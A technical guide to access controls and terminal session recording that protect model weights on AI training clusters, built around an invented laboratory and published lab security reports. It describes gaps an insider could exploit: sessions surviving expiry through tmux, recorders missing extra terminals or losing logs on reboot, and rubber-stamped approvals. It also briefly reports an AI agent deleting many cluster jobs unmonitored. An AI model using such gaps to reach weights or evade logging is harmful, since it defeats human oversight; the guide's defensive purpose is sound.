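# Session recording and privileged access management for engineers on AI training clusters

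## What engineers do on a training cluster and what these controls must protect

An AI laboratory trains its models on a cluster, a large group of computers joined by a fast network and attached to shared storage. Training produces weights, the numbers a model has learned, and whoever has the file that contains them can run the model. Researchers and engineers need that file for ordinary work, so a laboratory cannot simply lock it away. Privileged access management is the set of rules and tools that grant, limit, record and withdraw powerful access. Session recording adds a replayable record of what appeared on screen during an interactive session, and sometimes of what the person typed. Companies have long used both to monitor system administrators, whose accounts can change or delete almost anything. On a training cluster, these controls must also cover some ordinary accounts, because an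 account that can read the directory holding the weights may be worth more to a thief than full control of the company's web server.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, explains why the weights need protection. They are the product of all the expensive parts of developing a model, which are computing power, data and research. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and machines to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security around one of its Claude models, adds that a thief could run the model on outside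 machines, beyond the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

From here on, the example is an invented laboratory. It has 400 people with accounts on its cluster, 60 of whom handle weights. Its main model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers it learned.

### A working day

Ruth is one of the 60. From her laptop, she connects to a login node over SSH, the standard encrypted protocol for remote command lines. People connect to a login node first, and edit files and submit jobs from there. A few login nodes serve all 400 people. Training doesn't run on these nodes, but they attach to the same shared storage as the rest of the cluster, so anyone with the right permissions can open the model's files from them. Ruth checks on last night's runs, reads some logs and renames a folder. All of this is text in a terminal, the kind of work session recording suits best.

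Next she opens a Jupyter notebook, a web page where she writes short pieces of code and sees the result of each one underneath. The page is in her browser, but the code runs on a compute node, one of the machines with GPUs that run the cluster's jobs. She loads a few layers of the model and plots how their values have changed since Monday. A terminal recording captures none of this because she didn't use a terminal, so the record has to come from the notebook server and the compute node's operating system.

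Around eleven she uses a desktop editor to fix a bug. The editor's window is on her laptop, but a helper program on the login node reads and writes the files, runs the searches and opens more terminals. An AI coding agent may issue some of the commands under her account.

After lunch Ruth submits a job, which is a script and a request for, say, 64 GPUs for six hours. The job scheduler, software such as Slurm or Kubernetes that decides which compute nodes run each job, queues it and starts it at 19:40, when she is at home. The script then runs with her permissions while she has no session open. A recording of her afternoon would contain the command that submitted the job and perhaps the script's name. The remaining information about the job is in the scheduler's accounting records and the compute nodes' logs.

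Ruth's last task on a normal Tuesday is to prepare the model for testing. She starts from a checkpoint, a saved state of a training run that contains the weights and usually the optimizer data needed to resume. The optimizer is the part of the training software that calculates how far to adjust each weight. Testing needs only the weights, so a conversion program reads the checkpoint, drops the optimizer data, rounds the weights to a shorter format and writes a smaller set of files. She then copies these files to a second cluster, where colleagues evaluate the model. The conversion and the copy are both bulk weight operations, meaning actions that read, copy, convert or move a large part of a model's weights.

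### How large the files are

File size is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 2 bytes, the usual format for running a model, one trillion parameters take 2 TB. A full checkpoint in this laboratory stores 14 bytes per parameter: the 2-byte working value, a 4-byte full-precision copy, and two 4-byte running averages that the optimizer keeps. For one trillion parameters, that is 14 TB. Engineers also compress weights further to make the model cheaper to run, which reduces its quality somewhat.

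| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB |
| Weights in the usual 16-bit format | 2 | 2 TB |
| Full checkpoint with optimizer data | 14 | 14 TB |

RAND assumed that frontier models are terabytes in size and will keep growing, which makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. This holds at the edge of the cluster, where limits on outbound traffic can make removing 2 TB slow and conspicuous. Size helps much less inside the cluster, where routine traffic is far larger. If the training run saves a full checkpoint every four hours, it writes 84 TB a day. A 2 TB copy of the 16-bit weights is about 2.4 percent of that, even before counting traffic from converting and evaluating checkpoints.

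Training software commonly splits a checkpoint into many files, written by different machines. A 14 TB checkpoint spread evenly over 1,024 GPUs becomes 1,024 files of just under 14 GB each. A log entry for one file therefore covers about a thousandth of the checkpoint, and finding the size of the whole operation requires a running total by person and by model.

### One log entry and three explanations

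Suppose the storage system logs that at 17:55 Ruth's account read 2 TB of converted weights and wrote them to a storage location outside the cluster. The entry would be the same whether Ruth was stealing the model, someone else was using her account, or she had typed the wrong destination.

If Ruth is the thief, almost everything about the event is normal. She used her own account, laptop and security key, and she may well have had permission to read the files. Only her purpose was wrong, and a storage log doesn't record purpose. The laboratory needs a reason she gave beforehand to compare with what she did, and ideally a second person's approval. Anthropic asks for both before any employee gets access to weights, and the permission expires automatically.

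When an account is stolen, the useful evidence is about the machine and network being used. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists several controls that use such evidence. Only approved, company-managed devices can sign in to systems that contain weights. Privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, so a stolen credential doesn't work on the thief's own computers. These controls rely on differences between Ruth and someone impersonating her, so they don't stop Ruth from misusing her own access. They are also weaker if the intruder works through her laptop, in which case calling her may do more than another log to establish who is using the account.

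The mistake is probably the most common of the three, though nobody publishes counts. In this case, the laboratory wants to know what Ruth was trying to do, and a recording of the minutes before the copy may well show it. For example, she might have pasted a destination from last month's notes. Without a recording, the laboratory could not confirm even a benign explanation. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarizes the company's report, describes how an AI agent working for an employee deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring covered the session.

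If a laboratory wrongly blames Ruth for a stranger's theft and suspends her, it loses a researcher and may leave the stranger with another way in. If it treats every copy sent to the wrong place as a crime, its staff will learn not to report these mistakes, and a misplaced copy of the weights is harmless only until someone else finds it.

### What RAND recommended

Much of the risk to model weights comes from how many copies exist and how many people can open them. RAND recommended that laboratories centralize all copies on a few monitored, access-controlled systems, authorize fewer people to reach them, and run insider-threat programs, which combine staff vetting, training, reporting channels and monitoring.

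These recommendations are part of a scale of five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. Security Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and Security Level 2 is meant to stop opportunistic professionals. Security Level 3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, so a laboratory that wants protection from its own staff has to aim for at least that level. Security Level 4 is for the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, in practice mostly state agencies, and Security Level 5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

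RAND argued that cutting the number of authorized people need not stop work, because people use weights constantly but seldom need free access to the whole file. A copy-resistant interface, which lets them use the model without giving them the weights, is enough in most cases. RAND placed its requirements for such interfaces at Security Level 3. Ruth's day mostly fits this pattern. The evaluation team wants the model's answers, which a server can return without giving anyone the file, and a service could do the conversion for her. Only the notebook needed raw weights, and only from a few layers. Many of the 60 might never need the file. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic described a similar aim of providing research tools "without direct access to model weights".

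RAND based its advice on expert judgment. Its researchers read widely and interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six national security officials, but only two specialists in insider threats. They reported significant disagreements and warned that not every expert backed every recommendation. Centralizing copies and cutting access need little proof, because having fewer locations and fewer people with access leaves fewer ways for something to go wrong. But interviews can't be used to measure how well an insider-threat program catches a determined researcher.

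Limits on data volume cannot protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to cover them. Such insights are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. But a page of notes on a training method might take only 5 KB, which is 400 million times smaller than the laboratory's weights, so no volume limit would stop someone from copying it out. People can also reveal its contents in a conversation or conference talk, or read them on someone's screen.

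For this reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization their central principle, so that fewer people know the whole of any method and fewer machines hold it. They define five further levels for insights, which build on the levels for weights and introduce insider-threat programs at the third. A laboratory may reasonably choose different levels for each, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights. A recording of Ruth's terminal may be very useful to someone who wants to know how the laboratory trains its models, even if it is nearly useless to someone who wants the 2 TB file, so the archive of recordings needs its own protection.

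### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which aims to protect model weights from most attackers, is unusually explicit about which insiders it covers. It covers basic insider risk, which Anthropic defines as risk from people who have no lasting or temporary access to systems that process model weights. It excludes sophisticated insider risk, which comes from people who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

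An insider counts as "sophisticated" here if they can request access to the weights, whatever their skill. A new hire who can fill in the request form therefore qualifies, while a brilliant hacker in the accounts department is a basic insider. Ruth and all her colleagues among the 60 are sophisticated insiders too, so ASL-3 does not guarantee protection against the people whom privileged access management and session recording govern on a training cluster.

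The exclusion took its present form on May 14, 2025, in what Anthropic called a minor revision of a footnote. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 22 the company announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), the AI safety researcher objected the next day that lowering the bar at the last minute "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work". He doubted that the change was small, because the company had not said what share of its employees could get such access or what "systems that process model weights" meant.

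Greenblatt's most important argument for anyone building these controls is that criminals typically get in by hacking an employee and using that employee's access. A company can therefore hardly claim strong protection from organized crime if the excluded group includes a large share of its technical staff. The controls against stolen credentials in Anthropic's list partly address this, since they can stop an outsider who has Ruth's password even if they cannot stop Ruth herself. They do not fully address it, because an intruder on Ruth's own laptop looks much like her.

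A second dispute, later in 2025, concerned staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host Anthropic's models in their data centers. A critic argued publicly that a team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing and physical access to the machines, could probably extract the weights. ASL-3 promises protection from corporate espionage, so the critic reasoned that Anthropic was breaking its own policy unless a hosting company's staff count as insiders.

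Two Anthropic employees replied. One, a senior security officer, wrote that ASL-3 protections cover every environment where the company deploys its models, including cloud providers. The other argued that the May revision had put this threat out of scope, and that "insider" naturally covers anyone with authorized access, regardless of employer. The critic answered that this reading would expand the excluded group to about 2,000 or 3,000 people, when most readers of the policy would have guessed 50 to 100. The second employee did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to weights. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with that authorization, and even after asking around, he was not sure why the policy referred to access to systems instead.

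That concession shrank the excluded group, but it also put data center staff who lack authorization back among the attackers ASL-3 is supposed to stop. Another participant defended the cloud companies, saying that Amazon's servers give its own operators no way to read customers' data and that an outside security firm had examined the design and found no gaps in that claim. The critic replied that people with physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. Neither side persuaded the other. The critic's narrower complaint, that the wording is ambiguous, seems undeniable to me because a defender of the policy has said he cannot explain it.

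The employee had promised to push for clearer language. In February 2026 Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights" and still excluded them, saying that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* repeats the exclusion and says that no frontier AI developer currently meets the higher bar. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a company plan to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders". Thezvi thinks the company is some way from achieving this.

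The invented laboratory must also decide who counts as a dangerous insider before it can configure anything. It has 60 if the term covers only people with permission to read the weights, and 400 if it covers anyone with access to a system that processes them, because every account can run jobs on the compute nodes. The second number is higher if the laboratory rents its machines from a cloud company. It makes sense to use both definitions. Rules about who may open the weights, and for how long, apply to the 60. Recording applies to all 400, since a wrongly set permission or a stolen password can give any of the other 340 the same access as Ruth.

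## Granting access to weights for a limited time and purpose

The simplest way to give 60 engineers access to the weights is to put their accounts permanently in a group that can read the weights directory. This is standing access, permission that a person holds whether or not they are using it. Nobody has to spend time requesting access, but an intruder who takes over any of the 60 accounts can read the weights at any time. Under just-in-time access, nobody holds the permission by default. A person requests it for a stated purpose, and it expires automatically. Laboratories usually combine this with two-party approval, in which a second person must authorize the request before access is granted.

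### One request, from login to expiry

On Tuesday afternoon Ruth needs to convert last night's checkpoint into the smaller files that the evaluation team uses. Suppose the laboratory runs Teleport, a commercial tool that sits between users and servers and issues access credentials. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a comparable tool that the company built, AccessManager.

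Ruth first signs in with a hardware security key, a small device that she plugs into her laptop and touches. The key works only with the web address where she registered it, so a fake login page can't collect anything a thief could reuse. Teleport then issues a certificate for her everyday roles, which let her reach the login nodes and submit jobs but not open the weights. Teleport can also require another touch of the key for each new session, which makes it harder for malicious software on her laptop to open one while she is away.

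Next she states a reason, which Teleport can require. "Convert the checkpoint from step 48,000 for Wednesday's evaluation", with a ticket number, gives an approver something to check and an investigator something to compare with the logs, which "Research" would not.

An engineer requesting access also has to specify which model she needs, whether she needs to read or write, and on which machines. To convert a checkpoint, for example, she might need to read one checkpoint directory and write to one output directory, on one node. Read-only access is enough to steal the weights, though administrators often treat it as safe. Write access carries a different risk, which is that someone could damage or replace the model.

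Teleport can limit Ruth to machines with a certain label and to a certain Unix account on them. The storage system decides which files that account can open, so the laboratory has to tie each Teleport role to a Unix group with permission on the right directories. Teleport can add her to the group when she logs in. Without this link, a grant limited to the right machine could still let Ruth open every checkpoint.

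People tend to request the broad role they already know. To counter this, OpenAI connected GPT-4 to AccessManager in 2024. When a user searches for a resource, the model suggests specific roles that give access to it. A person can catch a wrong suggestion when making the request, and again during approval, if the role's policy requires it.

The request then goes to the approvers named in the policy. In Teleport, the administrator sets who may review a request and how many approvals it needs, and nobody can approve their own. Ruth's colleague Omar reads the reason, scope and duration, and approves with his own security key. Anthropic requires the second person's authorization "at the time of the request", which rules out blanket approval in advance. It expects that an intruder who takes over one account will then be less likely to reach the weights, and that security staff will have less access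 to monitor.

At 14:00 Teleport issues Ruth a new certificate, a signed file that contains her name, her roles and an end time of 18:00. Each server can check the signature and the time itself, so her access ends on schedule without anyone having to revoke it. If Ruth reports her laptop stolen at 15:00, the certificate on it remains valid for three more hours. To end her access sooner, an administrator can place a Teleport lock on the user or device, which rejects new connections and cuts existing ones.

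### What is still open at six o'clock

Expiry reliably stops new logins, but work already under way may continue because computers generally check permission only at the start of an action.

| What Ruth has at 18:00 | What happens without further measures | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| An open terminal on the conversion node | It keeps working, because the server checked her certificate at login | A setting that disconnects sessions at expiry |
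| A program reading the checkpoint | It usually keeps reading, because Linux checks permission when a program opens a file | Ending her processes on that node |
| Weights loaded in a notebook | They stay in memory | Stopping the process behind the notebook |
| A job waiting in the queue | It fails at launch if she has lost the permission by then | A separate identity for the job |
| A copy in another directory | It stays there | Limits on where anyone can write weights, and searches for stray copies |

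Teleport can disconnect sessions when a certificate expires, but an administrator has to turn this on. Disconnecting may not be enough, because many researchers use tmux, a program that keeps a terminal running after the connection drops. The node must therefore also end any processes the session left running. Removing a researcher from the Unix group doesn't cut off these processes' access, because each running process keeps the list of groups it started with.

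Strictly enforcing the 18:00 limit wastes the whole run if the conversion needs another ten minutes. A warning at 17:30 gives Ruth time to request an extension, which should require a new approval from Omar or another approver. Better still, the conversion could run as a job with its own permission, so that it can continue after Ruth's grant ends.

### How much exposure this removes

A week has 168 hours, so 60 people with standing access create 10,080 account-hours of exposure. If the same people instead make 90 four-hour access requests a week, exposure falls to 360 account-hours, or about 3.6 percent as much. On average, about two accounts can then open the weights at any moment instead of 60, though more can during working hours and hardly any at night.

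The 3.6 percent is a fair estimate of the remaining risk only if a thief takes over an account at a random moment and has to use it at once. An intruder who can wait has a much better chance. Ninety requests a week among 60 people is 1.5 per person. If requests arrive at random, the chance that a given person receives at least one grant in a week is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78 percent. Someone who controls Ruth's laptop for a week will therefore probably get a chance to use her access. The time limit still helps, because it confines the intruder to hours when Ruth is likely to be at work and may notice something odd.

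The calculation does not account for a dishonest employee. Ruth could give a true reason, get a proper approval and then misuse the access while it lasts. Four hours is long enough, since reading 2 TB in that time takes an average of 139 MB per second, about a seventh of the rate at which the training run writes its checkpoints. Other controls have to limit what she can copy and where she can send it. The grant adds only a dated record of her reason and a colleague who knew about it. This helps explain why Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes people who can request temporary access, even though the company requires two-party approval.

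Exceptions can also undo the improvement. Five accounts with standing access, whether human or automated, add 840 account-hours a week, more than twice the total for all 90 grants. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that research sometimes needs exceptions, with other controls to compensate. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work in 2025. A laboratory that reports only its approved grants may therefore omit most of its exposure.

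### Who approves, and for how long

An approver should understand the work and not depend on the requester, but few people meet both conditions. Omar knows whether anyone needs the checkpoint from step 48,000, but he may hesitate to refuse Ruth's request if he might need her to approve his own tomorrow. A security officer doesn't depend on Ruth in this way, but might not know enough about the work to recognize an unnecessary request. A sensible rule for this laboratory is to have a colleague who knows the project approve each request, bar people from approving their own manager's requests, and notify security staff whenever the scope includes a full checkpoint. Security staff can also look for pairs of people who approve nearly all of each other's requests.

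People who approve requests for access to the weights don't need that access themselves. If the two permissions are separate, a thief who takes over an approver's account can approve requests but can't use the account to open the weights. If 12 approvers share 90 requests a week, each handles seven or eight.

Someone who maintains the access tool and can edit its policy without a second person's approval can make themselves an approver or remove the approval requirement. OpenAI requires several people to approve infrastructure code before anyone merges it into its deployment branch. This rule also protects the access policy if the policy is part of that code.

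Shorter grants reduce exposure but can require more approvals. Suppose 60 of the week's 90 tasks need one hour and the other 30 need the full four hours.

| Rule | Approvals per week | Account-hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Every grant lasts four hours | 90 | 360 |
| Every grant lasts one hour, with renewals | 180 | 180 |
| People request between one and four hours | 90 | 180 |

Letting people choose how long their access lasts halves the exposure without any extra approvals, as long as they don't select four hours every time out of habit. A one-hour default on the form and a button for giving access back early would help. The laboratory would still need to set a maximum, because if it allowed week-long grants, 60 people who each renewed on Monday would in effect have standing access again.

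### Training runs that last for weeks

A three-week training run needs to write checkpoints for 504 hours. If it used Ruth's permission, she would need 126 four-hour grants in a row, or one long grant that would defeat the purpose of the system. The run would also stop if she left and the laboratory closed her account.

Each training run should have its own account, separate from any person's. The account needs permission to read the run's starting checkpoint and training data and to write to its checkpoint directory. It doesn't need permission to log in to other machines, read other models or connect to the internet. An engineer requests the run, a second person approves it, and the permission lasts until the run ends.

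The credential can still be short-lived. Kubernetes can give each job a token that expires after about an hour and replace it while the job runs. A stolen token soon stops working, and Kubernetes issues no more once the job has ended. Slurm normally runs a job under the account of whoever submitted it, so a laboratory using Slurm can create an account for the run and have a service submit the job under that account after approval.

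If an engineer can change the training script after a run has been approved, she can make the job do anything its identity permits. The approval should therefore cover a specific version of the code, and the scheduler should start only that version. Engineers who open a terminal inside a running job to debug it also get the job's permissions. The laboratory should treat opening a terminal as a request for access to weights, with the same approval and time limit.

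Automated accounts make up a large part of the remaining exposure because they work around the clock. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Anthropic's internal services must also now verify each other's identity before they communicate. OpenAI has disclosed less about the identities its automated jobs use, although its job posting for the manager of its identity and access platform lists judgment about "workload identity", the usual industry term for them.

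### When a run fails at night

Emergency access lets an engineer bypass normal approval to fix an urgent fault, such as the main training run stopping at night. Using it raises an alert, and someone reviews the access afterwards. A laboratory can easily make this access too broad, because most repairs don't involve reading the weights. To fix a stopped run, the on-call engineer needs the error logs and permission to take a broken machine out of service and restart the job. The laboratory can grant these permissions in advance without giving the engineer access to the model's files, because the restarted job loads its last checkpoint under its own identity.

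Sometimes the checkpoint itself is damaged and a person has to inspect it. Even then, waking a second person to approve access may cost less than expected. If the run uses 1,024 GPUs at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, an idle hour costs about $2,000, and a 20-minute wait for approval costs less than $700. With ten times as many GPUs, the wait costs nearly $7,000, which is still small next to the value of the weights. A laboratory can reasonably page a backup approver first and open the emergency route only if nobody answers within, say, 15 minutes.

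For emergency access, the engineer signs in with a hardware key, states the fault and gets access to the one affected checkpoint for an hour. The system pages the security team immediately and records the session. The next working day, someone who wasn't involved compares the recording with the stated fault. One emergency use a month may simply reflect unreliable hardware, but one every few days suggests that the normal process is too slow or that people are using emergency access to avoid it.

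The access tool can also fail, possibly in the same outage that stopped the run. The laboratory therefore needs credentials that work without it, such as two hardware keys, kept in separate safes, that two people must use together. Staff should practice using them, because a procedure that nobody has tried since the last reorganization may well fail in an emergency.

### What laboratories have disclosed

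Anthropic's 2025 description of two-party approval is still the clearest account of how access is requested. Its February 2026 report describes a second employee approving access to weights "and other sensitive resources", but withholds part of the description for public safety reasons. The hourly re-authentication and the device and network location checks described in the same report still apply after approval. The August 2026 update reports a reduction in standing access but doesn't give the number of accounts before or after, so outsiders can't tell whether the reduction was large.

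OpenAI sets stricter or looser policies in AccessManager, its access request tool, depending on the resource. Storage that contains weights requires approval from more than one person, and grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. Two years later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", among other changes. This is consistent with the earlier account, which promised expiring grants only for sensitive resources, but it shows that some standing access remained after AccessManager was introduced. In November 2026 OpenAI announced another internal security sprint, in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral will use its models to test its defenses.

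*Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book by Google engineers, describes the company's general approach to securing its services but does not cover model weights specifically. It recommends approval by a second person for sensitive actions, and an emergency route that leaves a record for later review. Under Google's Zero Touch Prod policy, people change production systems only through automation, through software that checks the change first, or through that emergency route. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses weights, and its 2025 version tied more capable models to higher levels on RAND's security scale, but it set goals and did not describe how a researcher gets access.

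In November 2026, Reuters reported on security concerns at OpenAI in a story that AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, beginning before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Their main example was a single repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search through it.

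OpenAI replied that it had restricted access to sensitive work and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said its main repository contains neither all of its code nor its model weights. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) summarizes another complaint, that nobody regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments for testing models. OpenAI said its internal tools now receive regular reviews.

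The sources are anonymous, and much of what they describe may be out of date. The complaints are mostly about code and research documents, while OpenAI's most specific assurance is about weights, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. A company can protect its weights with approvals and time limits while still giving most of its engineers access to its training methods.

Reuters also described the case that prompted its story, in which US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer had also used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November 2026. If the filing is right, broad permission to read internal documents helped someone whose login the company had no reason to block.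 An internal search tool should therefore return only documents that the person searching has permission to open, and permission to read weights shouldn't include wider access to documents.

### Lost research time

The main objection to these controls is that they slow research down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. According to EconoTimes, citing the Reuters report, comparatively open research practices also help the companies recruit and encourage creative work. A researcher who can look at any model may notice something that nobody would have thought to request access to find.

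Security work has taken time from the laboratories' other work. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers to security and safeguards, paused most new product features, and put security ahead of research where necessary. These were the effects of whole security programs. OpenAI's included pausing workloads and rebuilding the isolated environments in which they run, and Anthropic's included blocking outbound traffic from its clusters by default. Neither company's account separates out the time people spend waiting for approvals, so we can't tell from either how much just-in-time access slows work.

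If each of the 90 weekly requests takes ten minutes to fill in and approve, the invented laboratory will spend 15 hours a week on them, or 15 minutes for each of its 60 people. That seems modest, but some requests could take much longer. A researcher in another time zone might wait four hours for approvers in California to wake up. The laboratory should measure the slowest tenth of requests as well as the average, and make sure that some approvers are awake whenever its researchers are.

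Copy-resistant interfaces and a service that converts checkpoints would also cut the number of requests. The remaining requests would be unusual, so it would be easier to justify taking a few minutes of a colleague's attention for each. None of this fully answers the objection about curiosity, because researchers will explore less if they have to explain themselves first. A laboratory that limits access has to accept some of that loss.

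### Approvals given without reading

Omar sees seven or eight requests a week, and almost all are honest. The whole laboratory gets 90 a week, or 4,680 a year. If one of these is malicious, an approver who accepts everything without reading will be right 99.98 percent of the time and will also please the engineers who ask. Approvers get almost no reward for reading carefully, so their attention will probably fade.

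Evidence from other kinds of review supports this worry. Anthropic found that employees who approve coding agents' commands catch little, probably because so few of the commands are malicious. In August 2026 it described a similar problem with the automated checks on its training environments, the tasks its models practice on. Reviewers dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By that spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. These reviewers were judging software, not a colleague's request, so the failure rate for access approvals could be higher or lower.

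Anthropic's remedy for the training environments was to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning. Before Omar sees an access request, software can check whether the ticket exists, whether Ruth works on that model, and whether she has asked for more than such tasks usually need. It can then show him only what is unusual, such as a first request for a full checkpoint. He should also have to choose a reason when he approves a request that failed a check.

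The laboratory can measure approvers' attention directly by sending them test requests with an obvious fault, such as a model that the requester doesn't work on. It should tell staff that such tests exist, and use the results to improve the form, not to punish people. Even if approvers catch all 20 test requests in a quarter, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident only that they miss fewer than about 14 percent of requests like these. A request with a subtler fault and a plausible reason would be harder to catch.

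Even an approver who doesn't read the requests makes theft somewhat harder, because an intruder with one stolen account must wait for someone else to act. The delay is more useful if the system also notifies Ruth's phone whenever anyone requests access in her name. She will notice that a request at 16:20 on her day off is strange, even if Omar doesn't.

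## Recording terminal sessions on login nodes

Once Omar has given his approval, the laboratory has Ruth's stated reason for opening the weights. To compare that reason with what she did, it also needs a record of her session. Terminal sessions are the easiest to record, and all 400 people connect through a few login nodes, so recorders on those machines cover everyone.

### A place between the person and the shell

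A terminal was once a screen and keyboard wired to a computer. Linux imitates this in software with a pseudo-terminal, which Linux man-pages' *pty(7)* describes as a pair of virtual devices connected by a two-way channel. The shell, the program that reads commands and starts other programs, uses one end as if it were a real terminal. The SSH server uses the other end. The shell receives whatever the server writes as typed input, and the server encrypts the shell's output and sends it to Ruth's laptop.

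A recorder adds a second pseudo-terminal. It takes the shell's place on the existing one, starts the shell on the new one, and passes text between the two while keeping a copy. Everything the shell prints on Ruth's screen has to go through the recorder. The recorder receives unencrypted text because the SSH server decrypts her typing before the recorder gets it and encrypts the shell's output after the recorder passes it on.

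### Tlog from login to replay

Tlog is a free recorder of this kind that Red Hat includes in its version of Linux. When Ruth logs in, the SSH server looks up which shell to start for her. On many company machines, it gets this information from SSSD, a login service that connects Linux to the company's central list of users. If the laboratory has chosen to record Ruth, SSSD lists tlog's recorder as her shell and puts the name of her real shell in an environment variable, a setting that programs inherit when they start.

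The recorder prints a warning that it is recording the session, then starts the real shell on a new pseudo-terminal. The recorder runs under a dedicated user account so that Ruth can't interfere with it. It gathers the text passing through it into messages, and by default tlog sends each one when it reaches 2,048 bytes or after ten seconds. The messages are in JSON, a text format with named fields, and go to the journal, the standard Linux system log.

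To watch a session, an administrator finds the recording's identifier and gives it to tlog-play, which prints the text again with its original pauses. The administrator can double the speed, skip ahead or follow a session in progress, but can't rewind. The administrator's window should be the same size as Ruth's, because tlog-play doesn't resize it and full-screen programs such as editors would otherwise look scrambled.

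### One record, field by field

Tlog's documentation gives a short example, in which a user pastes the command `date` into a terminal.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `ver` | 2.1 | Version of the record format |
| `host` | server.example.com | Machine that made the recording |
| `rec` | A long identifier | Which recording on that machine |
| `user` | johndoe | Account that logged in |
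| `term` | xterm | Type of terminal |
| `session` | 324 | Number Linux gave this login session |
| `id` | 23 | Twenty-third message in the recording |
| `pos` | 345349 | Milliseconds since the start, or about 5 minutes 45 seconds |
| `time` | 1600718060.667 | Clock time in seconds since the start of 1970, which is September 21, 2020 |
| `timing` | `=80x24<5+1>6+3>30+6>20` | Order and pace of events |
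| `in_txt` | `date` and Enter | What the user typed or pasted |
| `out_txt` | The command, the date and a new prompt | What appeared on screen |
| `in_bin`, `out_bin` | Empty | Bytes that aren't valid text |

The `timing` field specifies how tlog-play replays the text. `=80x24` gives the window size in columns and rows. `<5` takes five characters of input, the word `date` and the Enter key, which arrived together because the user pasted them. One millisecond later (`+1`), `>6` prints the first six characters of output, which are the command and its line break. After three more milliseconds, `>30` prints the line with the date, and six milliseconds after that, `>20` prints the prompt.

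The date on the example's screen is in November 2015, nearly five years before the timestamp, presumably because someone added the timestamp to an old example. In a real case, an investigator should rely on the `time` field, since the screen shows only what some program printed. The `id` field numbers messages consecutively from one, so a gap means that part of the recording is missing. tlog-play stops at a gap unless the administrator tells it to continue.

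### Settings to check before relying on it

SSSD records nobody by default, so installing tlog has no effect until an administrator sets the scope. This laboratory would set it to `all`, for the same reasons it chose to record all 400 accounts.

Tlog also leaves out typed input by default. Red Hat's *Recording sessions* warns that turning it on captures every password in plain text. Typed commands usually still appear in the recorded output, because a terminal normally displays what people type. In the example, the `in_txt` field would be empty under the default, but `date` would still appear in `out_txt`. Programs that ask for a password turn this display off, which keeps the password out of the recording. I would leave input recording off on login nodes, since the commands are readable without it and a store of everyone's passwords would be a target for attackers.

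The default that could do the most damage is the setting that keeps the journal in memory. Red Hat's *Configuring session recording by using the CLI* states that a reboot then erases all recordings, so a login node crash during an incident would destroy the evidence. Writing the journal to disk fixes this, but the node's administrators could still delete the recordings, so the laboratory should also forward each message to a separate log server as it arrives. The forwarding rule should select messages by the recorder's dedicated user account, because any program can write to the log under tlog's name.

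When someone has several terminals open over a single SSH connection, tlog records only one of them by default. Linux gives all the terminals the same session number, and tlog doesn't start a second recording for a number it is already recording. A contributor to tlog proposed an option to remove this limit, and reported that recording without the limit had produced no duplicates on machines used mainly as SSH gateways. The laboratory can remove the limit or set its SSH servers to allow only one session per connection.

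### On the host or at a gateway

Tlog records sessions by running as a login shell on the host where the person is working. Instead of tlog, a site can use a vendor's agent, which is a program that handles SSH connections on the same host, or a gateway, which is a separate machine that every connection passes through.

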